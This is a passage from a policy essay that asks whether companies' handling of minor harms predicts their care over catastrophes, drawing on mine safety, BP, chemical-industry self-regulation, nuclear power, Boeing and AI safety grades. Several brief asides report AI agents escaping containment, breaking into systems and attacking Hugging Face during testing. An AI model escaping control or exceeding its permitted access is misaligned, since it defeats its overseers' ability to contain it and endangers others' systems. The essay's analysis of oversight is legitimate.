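| Each near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1 to 16 days lost in total, compared with none | 2.55 | 0.95 (could be chance) |
| 17 to 100 days lost, compared with none | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 days lost, compared with none | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Much of the strong link between small accidents and later deaths in the middle column comes from mine size. A mine with 2,000 workers will have more crushed fingers and more deaths than a gravel pit with five, even if both take the same care. The right-hand column compares mines that worked similar hours, and its first four rows also allow for the other kinds of accident. Most of the effect disappears, but among mines of similar size, those that lost more than 100 days to injuries still had well over twice the odds of a death the following year.

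Even that only modestly helps predict deaths at any single mine. If a mine with no days lost has a 0.2% chance of a death next year, a mine of the same size with more than 100 days lost would have about a 0.54% chance. An inspector with time for only one visit should go to the second mine, but more than 99% of mines like it would have no deaths that year.

The result also depends on how researchers sort injuries by severity. In the official categories, injuries that caused no lost workdays predicted deaths slightly better than injuries that did, the opposite of the pattern expected from the triangle. When Yorio and Moore sorted mines by total days lost instead, the expected pattern reappeared. But they chose these groupings after trying several others, and researchers who try enough groupings will often find one that fits.

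A follow-up study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), weakened one of the findings. It covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, which partly overlaps with the first study's period. Once the researchers adjusted for hours worked, permanently disabling injuries no longer clearly predicted deaths. Near misses still predicted deaths, with an odds ratio of 1.03 per near miss.

They also found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death. The mines may have become more dangerous, or their managers may have started to report events that they used to ignore. If the second explanation is right, a long list of near misses can be a sign of honesty. AI companies' records are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic disclosed its model's break-ins, and a company that never looked for such incidents would have a cleaner record.

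Some small accidents come much closer to being fatal than others. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) listed the main causes of mining accidents at each level of severity. Handling materials caused about a third of the injuries that led to missed workdays, but it was not among the ten most common causes of death. Roof falls caused 73% of the near misses and about 9% of the deaths. Unlike a strained back, a roof fall that misses everyone is a warning of possible deaths, because the miners were mostly lucky and the same weak roof could kill someone next time.

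Studies of other industries suggest the same. *Analyzing the Risk of Transporting Crude Oil by Rail* (Mason, 2019) found that serious incidents became more frequent as minor ones accumulated. Both kinds of incident involved the same trains carrying the same cargo. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) compared American chemical plants' records of everyday injuries and illnesses with their records of major accidents. It found only a weak association, according to a Chinese-language safety blog, *落實日常安全管理就能夠預防重大意外事故發生嗎?* (2011).

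The mine studies are also of limited use for understanding catastrophes, because they counted a year with one death the same as a year with many. This kept a few disasters from distorting the results, but it means that the explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in 2010 counts no more than a single death under a falling rock. Researchers have to rely on investigations of individual cases to learn about disasters.

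### Fewer injuries before an explosion

On March 23, 2005, faulty instruments misled workers who were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, and they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. About 7,600 gallons shot out of a vent. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapor, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured more than 170. All the dead were in or near work trailers that BP had allowed too close to the equipment.

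BP had been getting better at preventing ordinary injuries. After the explosion it set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can devastate a plant and its neighbors.

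The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that its process safety was acceptable. It found that BP managed personal safety relatively effectively at the five refineries but had serious weaknesses in process safety at all of them.

Texas City is usually cited as a reason not to trust a low injury rate, but it also weakens the case for treating a high one as a warning. If plants that are careful about explosions and those that are careless are equally likely to have low injury rates, they are also equally likely to have high ones, so an observer can't infer anything about explosions from a high rate either. One refinery can't show that this is generally true, and the evidence from mines suggests that it isn't quite true. Still, pessimists who take no comfort at all from care over small harms can't treat neglect of them as a strong warning.

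Anyone who looked at the refinery's process safety would have had plenty of warning. The federal agency that investigates chemical accidents set out its findings in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007):

- The drum that overflowed had released flammable vapor on eight known occasions, and the refinery had investigated only three of them.
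- A legally required study of the pressure relief system was 13 years overdue.
- In 2004 the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other major accidents, which killed three people.
- The refinery's safety plan for 2005 named as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months."

The board found that managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005 but focused mostly on personal safety, while process safety kept deteriorating. It blamed cost-cutting for much of the decline. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after taking over the plant in 1999, and in 2004 its executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25%. The refinery reduced the control room operators for that part of the plant from two to one, then gave the remaining operator a third unit to run.

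The government was also watching the wrong figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, concentrated its inspections on plants with high injury rates. CBS News quoted the board's finding that this had reduced attention to rarer disasters like the one at Texas City. Putting off a study of relief valves for 13 years apparently would not prompt an inspection the way frequent falls from ladders would, which is the pattern that the case for outside pressure predicts.

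### The same mistake offshore

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) that both companies, the trade associations and American regulators had largely judged offshore safety by injuries and deaths from causes such as falls and dropped objects.

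According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP developed a robust system for managing risk after the Texas City refinery explosion, but the Macondo well did not benefit from it. Individual BP employees' performance plans contained no measures of process safety. Transocean recognised that it needed such measures but gave them too little weight when awarding bonuses.

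The companies' process safety records were more worrying than their injury records. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in 2000, and BP's own officials wrote that cost targets had played a part. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery followed in 2005. In December 2009, four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, oil and gas flowed up a well onto a Transocean rig in the North Sea. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quoted the board as saying that the North Sea incident "eerily foretold the fate of the Deepwater Horizon".

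The injury record did not predict the explosion. The board thought that good measures of process safety might have revealed problems beforehand, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *CSB*, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster usually find warnings. To know how reliable those warnings were, someone would have to count the rigs that had a similar near miss but no blowout.

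The same difficulty affects a broader remark by the board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso. He told reporters that several past investigations had found companies watching injury rates while "virtually overlooking looming process safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2012). But the board investigates plants that have had accidents, and plenty of other companies may have watched the same figures without having an explosion.

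Even so, the disasters at Grangemouth, at Texas City and in the Gulf are a better reason to judge a company by its record than anything in BP's injury statistics. They happened at different sites and in different lines of business, so local managers can't be the whole explanation. The board also found that Texas City had failed to apply the lessons of Grangemouth. If a company leaves a known hazard unfixed after a disaster, that is good evidence of how it will treat similar hazards.

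For AI, this suggests giving more weight to harms that could have become catastrophes. Thongbue Wongbandue's death was far worse than an AI agent's escape that injures nobody, but the escape is better evidence of whether a company can control its models. If California is right that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of its agents' escape, the closest parallel at Texas City is the eight vapor releases, five of which nobody investigated. A company could resolve every complaint about its companion chatbots and still be careless about containing its models in tests.

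A lesser harm can still be informative if it reveals how a company's leaders make decisions. BP's budget cuts affected training, maintenance and staffing together. If Mark Zuckerberg's reported impatience with caution over Meta's chatbots extends to the teams that test for dangerous abilities, the chatbot harms are a relevant warning. Outsiders can learn much less from those harms if the testing teams answer to someone else and have their own budget.

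### Companies that offend again

Criminologists have asked more broadly whether companies that break the law once tend to do so again. In *White Collar Crime* (1949), the sociologist Edwin Sutherland counted the decisions that courts and government agencies had made against 70 of the largest American corporations. He found 980, an average of 14 per company. Every company had at least one, and about 97% had two or more.

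Sutherland thought these figures showed that lawbreaking was normal in big business. They are much less useful for distinguishing between companies, because nearly all of them were repeat offenders. He also covered the companies' whole histories, so even a fairly careful firm had decades in which it could have been caught twice.

Differences between companies are easier to see over a short period. For their 1980 book *Corporate Crime*, Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager studied federal cases against large American companies in 1975 and 1976. About 60% of the companies faced at least one case in those two years, but roughly 8% of the manufacturers accounted for about half of the violations.

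A more recent figure looks low by comparison. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled before. Whether that is high depends on how many companies had settled before. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 10,000 large companies (2%) had settled before, and that 15 of the next 100 settlements involve one of those 200.

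chance of a new settlement for a company that settled before = 15 ÷ 200 = 7.5%

chance for any other company = 85 ÷ 9,800 = 0.9%

In this example, a previous offender is more than eight times as likely to offend as another company, yet over 92% of previous offenders don't offend again. Some of the difference would come from size and scrutiny. A global bank has more employees who might break the law than a regional furniture maker, and prosecutors watch a company more closely once it has signed an agreement with them.

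These studies support the idea that some companies have lasting bad habits. They don't show that the habits carry over from small harms to catastrophic ones, since they cover offences such as price-fixing, false advertising and pollution. They also count only the offences that authorities acted on, so a company whose harms all went unanswered, which is the kind the pessimists worry about, would have no recorded offences.

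### Grades for nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison for AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Reviewers graded the areas that matched their expertise and chose how to weight each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

The grade for "current harms" covers nine indicators, and only one of them is mainly a record of harm:

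- four sets of tests of how models behave (Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR, TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety)
- protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards
- watermarks that identify AI output
- user privacy
- major safety incidents and how the company responded
- military use

The grade for "safety frameworks" covers how a company's framework identifies risks, what steps it requires and who is in charge. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. "Information sharing" covers how open a company is about its products and risks, and its positions on regulation.

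The table converts the letters into points on the institute's scale, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing.

| Company | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | B+ (3.3) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | B- (2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | B- (2.7) |
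| Meta | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It runs from −1, when one falls steadily as the other rises, through 0, when there is no steady relationship, to 1, when they rise in step. To calculate it, we multiply each company's difference from the average in one column by its difference from the average in the other, then add up the nine products. Next, we square the differences, add up the squares in each column, and multiply the two sums together. The correlation is the first total divided by the square root of this result.

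current harms and safety frameworks: 5.28 ÷ √(7.36 × 7.76) = 0.70

current harms and existential safety: 3.51 ÷ √(7.36 × 2.94) = 0.75

Both correlations are high, as the pessimists would expect. Companies with better grades for current harms tend to have better grades for their work on catastrophic risk. But the pattern comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead in all these columns. Among the other six companies, the correlation between current harms and safety frameworks is only 0.12. The second correlation can't be calculated for those six because they all have an F for existential safety.

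The six companies with an F for existential safety may not be equally bad at it, however, because an F can cover a range of scores. The institute gave xAI an F overall for an average of 0.65 points, and Alibaba Cloud a D- for 0.87.

Meta and xAI are the main reason the pattern does not hold among the lower six. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety and its sexual companion chatbots, and xAI over Grok's sexualised images, yet both companies have published safety frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have better grades for current harms but no published framework. The institute observed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That suggests they were responding to outside pressure rather than showing their character, although Mistral, a European company, still had no framework.

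Nine companies are too few to support firm conclusions. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.70 correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.93. For the six lower-ranked companies, it would run from about −0.77 to 0.85, a range that includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

The previous edition of the index gives similar results, but they support the pessimists less. Across the eight companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, grades for current harms correlate at 0.48 with grades for safety frameworks and 0.76 with grades for existential safety. Without the top three companies, the first correlation drops to −0.58, so companies with better grades for current harms tended to have worse grades for frameworks. The institute added indicators for major incidents and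 military use in July, which might explain part of the rise in the first correlation from 0.48 to 0.70. The addition of Mistral also explains part of the rise, since the July correlation is 0.61 without it.

The grades may also be related because the same panel of experts graded every column, though not every expert graded all of them. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company may give it the benefit of the doubt in every column they grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this.

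The 0.70 correlation between grades for current harms and grades for safety frameworks could also simply mean that companies which publish more get better grades for everything. The institute relied mostly on public information and acknowledged that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety. Grades for information sharing correlate at 0.79 with those for current harms and at 0.93 with those for safety frameworks. After a standard adjustment for information sharing, the correlation between current harms and safety frameworks falls slightly below zero. That adjustment is very rough with so few companies, and openness may itself be a sign of care.

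A company can earn a good grade for its safety framework by writing a sound policy, which is very different from restraining itself voluntarily. The reviewers gave some weight to whether the promises would last, and criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. But none of the grades measures what a company did when caution would have cost it a lot of money. The evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C for current harms doesn't reflect the incident most like a catastrophic risk.

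The index also doesn't record which harms went unanswered. One reviewer cited the $375 million jury verdict against Meta as a reason to mark the company down, although for the victims the verdict was a response to the harm. If two companies had caused the same harm and only one had paid for it, the one that paid might well have received the lower grade.

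## How self-regulation worked in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

AI companies' safety frameworks are only a few years old, so they have no long-term results to study. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and aircraft manufacturers can also kill many people by mistake, and they have policed themselves to some extent for much longer. The chemical industry has the best data. American plants have to report their toxic pollution and serious accidents, so researchers can check whether companies that promised to improve did so.

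### A promise without penalties

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little for its reputation on its own.

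In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered process safety, pollution, workers' health, emergencies, transport and what customers did with the products.

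The codes required companies to make an effort but not to achieve specific results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

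The association increased pressure on its members gradually. At first only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing, according to Nash (2002) in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board began giving the names of the slowest companies to a committee, whose members urged them to do more, and some companies reportedly left the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show every member the ranking. Companies could also ask a visiting team to check their systems. The team checked that a company had a plan for, say, a chemical spill on a motorway, but did not test whether the plan worked.

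Outsiders found it hard to get information from member plants. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of them with nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association approved certification by independent auditors in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005.

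### Dirtier companies joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law required emergency action after a smaller spill. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

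Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They had more to gain from other members' advice and from the programme's good name. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen", since a company that had an accident or faced a lawsuit could point out that it followed the industry's accepted practices.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members deserve little of the credit. After 1990 non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it. They were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, because the difference was no longer clear when they compared the same companies before and after joining or leaving. Few companies had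 joined or left, so they had little data for that comparison.

The effect of a voluntary programme is difficult to separate from the kind of company that volunteers. The programme will look worse than it is if it attracts companies with stubborn pollution problems, and better than it is if it attracts companies that were about to clean up anyway.

Economists often deal with this by finding an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but affects its pollution in no other way. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there.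 Such plants give a fairer test of how membership affects pollution, as long as Dow doesn't also send its New Jersey technology to Louisiana.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its estimates drew on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and on the characteristics of the company's other plants. Plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Emissions in the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the gap was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

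### Fewer accidents at member plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also studied accidents in the industry between 1988 and 2001 and got the opposite result. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more accidents here too, with 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12 at non-members' plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in two ways how many accidents those plants would have had without Responsible Care.

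The main method used another instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of "hazardous air pollutants". Federal law forced companies to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so a company that emitted a lot of them could join at little extra cost and benefit from the publicity. The equipment used to cut them, which burns or absorbs waste gases, does little to stop a vessel from bursting, so this share should affect accidents only through membership. The model estimated the decision to join and the chance of an accident together to allow for hidden dangers that might influence both.

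| Plants | Serious accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, as the model estimates them with Responsible Care | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model estimates them without it | 4.31 |

reduction = 4.31 − 1.32 = 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year

That is a fall of 69.3%. The other method, matching, compared member plants with outside plants that looked equally likely to be members, based on their recorded features. It gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this estimate implies that the programme prevented about 29% of the accidents they would otherwise have had.

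The two estimates differ because matching can adjust only for dangers recorded in the data. If managers joined because they knew their plants had problems that no government database recorded, matching would compare those plants with safer ones and understate the programme's effect. The instrumental variable is supposed to correct for such hidden problems, but the result depends on the reasoning behind the instrument, which other economists have interpreted differently. Li and colleagues used the same pollution share but expected it to make companies less likely to join, because companies already paying for new equipment might not want further costs.

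The larger estimate is hard to accept in full. It implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants. The model also estimates that without the programme, members would have had 6.70 accidents involving process safety or the programme's codes per 100 plants. That can't be right, because those accidents are a subset of all accidents, and the table gives a rate of only 4.31 for all accidents. The main result passes only a lenient statistical test, and the effect on fatal accidents could be due to chance.

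The matching estimate is the safer one to use, and the effect it implies is still worthwhile. Across 1,037 member plants, 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants means about seven fewer accidents a year. At $26 million of property damage per accident, that would save roughly $180 million a year.

Any benefit may have been temporary. Li and colleagues found no clear difference in accidents between Responsible Care members and other companies from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members' most serious process safety incidents fell by 22% between 2017 and 2024, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to Responsible Care.

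Compulsory certification seems to have made little difference either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions. These results count somewhat against outside inspection as a solution, but the auditors were certifying management systems and could not fine a company or close a plant. Serious accidents were also so rare that the first study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

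### Why the two harms parted

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between pollution and accidents to their different costs to the company. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production, and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Companies can often prevent explosions without major investment if senior managers pay attention, and workers will help because they are the most likely to die. Cutting pollution usually means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment. Some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that spent money on reducing them might get nothing back.

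If both results are right, the same group of companies did worse on a diffuse harm and better on a sudden one. Anyone who used their emissions to predict how Responsible Care affected their accidents would have got the direction wrong. This is a serious problem for predicting companies' restraint on catastrophic risks from their conduct on lesser harms, at least where the lesser harm falls on strangers and the greater one on the company itself.

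This result only partly supports the companies' defenders. An accident that puts three workers in hospital is far less severe than Bhopal, and disasters of that size are too rare to study in this way. Members also had to worry about OSHA's inspectors and their own insurers. The pattern is what we would expect if outside pressure drove the improvement, since companies improved where failure would be expensive but not where it would cost them little.

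### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

Chemical makers created Responsible Care because they thought, as Dow vice president Dave Buzzelli recalled learning from Bhopal, that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King (2008) tested this belief in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*.

They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. After each accident they followed the share prices of other companies with chemical businesses for five days, and compared them with the prices that would normally have been expected. An average accident had these effects on rivals in the same line of business:

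- Before Bhopal, their shares lost about 0.3%.
- Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, they lost about 1.1%.
- After the start of Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

For a rival worth $10 billion, 1.1% is $110 million, lost because of an accident at somebody else's plant.

Responsible Care then removed most of this incentive to keep rivals careful. Barnett and King found that the programme protected rivals when a member company had an accident. They attribute this mainly to better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency centre so experts could respond quickly. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears.

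Some of that reassurance may have been deserved, if accidents were becoming rarer. But members' pollution was no better, and King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion instead of fixing the problem. A programme that calms investors faster than it improves plants weakens the pressure that led companies to create it. Companies also had little reason to join, because non-members' shares benefited just as much.

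Share prices are a noisy measure, and Barnett and King could explain only 1% to 2% of the movements. They checked whether investors had forgotten about Bhopal over time and found no clear sign of it.

### Hostages in nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident terrified the public, and power companies realized that another accident anywhere in the country could shut them all down. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the advice of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," its founding chairman said. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, adapts its title from that remark and describes the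 institute as a surprising success.

Every American company that operates a reactor belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and looking for bad habits and faulty equipment, and then grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but it discloses the grades when the companies' chief executives meet, so an executive with a poor plant has to face colleagues whose companies could suffer from its failings.

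A poor grade can also raise a power company's insurance premiums, because the industry's jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets them. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission considered a similar link between safety evaluations and insurance for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that evaluators might give their findings to both insurers and regulators.

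Peer pressure worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could shut a reactor down. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. Without the closure, the executives might well have gone on ignoring their peers.

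American reactors became far more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island. Emergency systems shut down the average reactor about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the 2000s. INPO's leaders told the drilling commission that self-regulation had transformed the industry, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* in World Nuclear News, an industry publication. They may be right, but the figures alone can't prove it, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years. Every operator also joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study chemicals partly to avoid this problem.

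Critics thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quoted an NRC official's complaint from 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Such complaints are hard to settle because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This encourages operators to speak frankly, but people who live beside a plant can't find out what grade it received.

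Inspectors from both the NRC and INPO could also miss the same danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, and INPO's visits had not caught the problem.

The drilling commission nevertheless admired INPO. It wrote that the oil industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any new body to supplement strong federal regulation. Oil & Gas Journal explained that the model would be harder for oil companies to copy because they use more varied technology than nuclear operators, have trade secrets to protect, and could break competition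 law by acting together. American power companies mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before anyone can sell it, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company itself selected and managed these employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of them.

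The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

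Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the new aircraft as much like the old one. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft also found a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

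On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

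Boeing's case suggests that fear of disaster may not keep a company careful. Boeing had built airliners for decades and knew how much a crash could hurt it, and the two crashes cost it more than $20 billion. Its recent record would also have given little reason to worry about its next model. Before 2018, the large American airlines, many of which flew Boeing aircraft, had gone nine years without a passenger dying in an accident.

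The crashes also show that a disaster at one company doesn't always hurt the others in a dangerous industry. Regulators grounded one model, and airlines could still buy from Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 airliners and Boeing 380. A company that expects to win customers from a rival's disaster has much less reason to help prevent it.

Delegation is sometimes justified. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than officials do. The danger came from letting Boeing control the employees who checked its work, with too few officials in a position to notice. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA power to approve those employees individually and forbade managers to interfere with their work.

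### Reports without punishment

One of the best-known arguments against punishing every mistake also comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

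The FAA set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts remove the names and publish warnings about dangers that other crews might meet.

A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, many of them about errors that hurt nobody and that no inspector would have seen.

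As with near misses in mines, a rise in these reports may only mean that people are being more honest, so the reports can't show how often errors happen. The number of crashes the system has prevented can't be known either, because so much else about flying has changed since 1976. But the system's logic is sound, because when learning about an error depends on the person who made it reporting it, punishing the error partly punishes that person for telling the truth.

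The same logic is less convincing for a whole company. A pilot who misreads a chart has nothing to gain from the mistake, whereas Boeing stood to gain from playing down MCAS. American environmental regulators have tried something similar, reducing penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that self-policing can help companies with good compliance records but is unlikely to help those with poor ones. That result favours the pessimists, because it suggests that regulators should look at a company's record before trusting it to inspect itself.

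For AI, forgiveness would make most sense for individual employees and for prompt reports of near misses. If the companies that disclosed their agents' break-ins fare no better than if they had hidden them, other companies will learn to look less hard for such incidents. Ketan Ramakrishnan has this worry about liability. But if forgiveness also covered a company's decision to ignore earlier warnings, it would protect the conduct that regulators most need to discover.

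### What AI companies would have to copy

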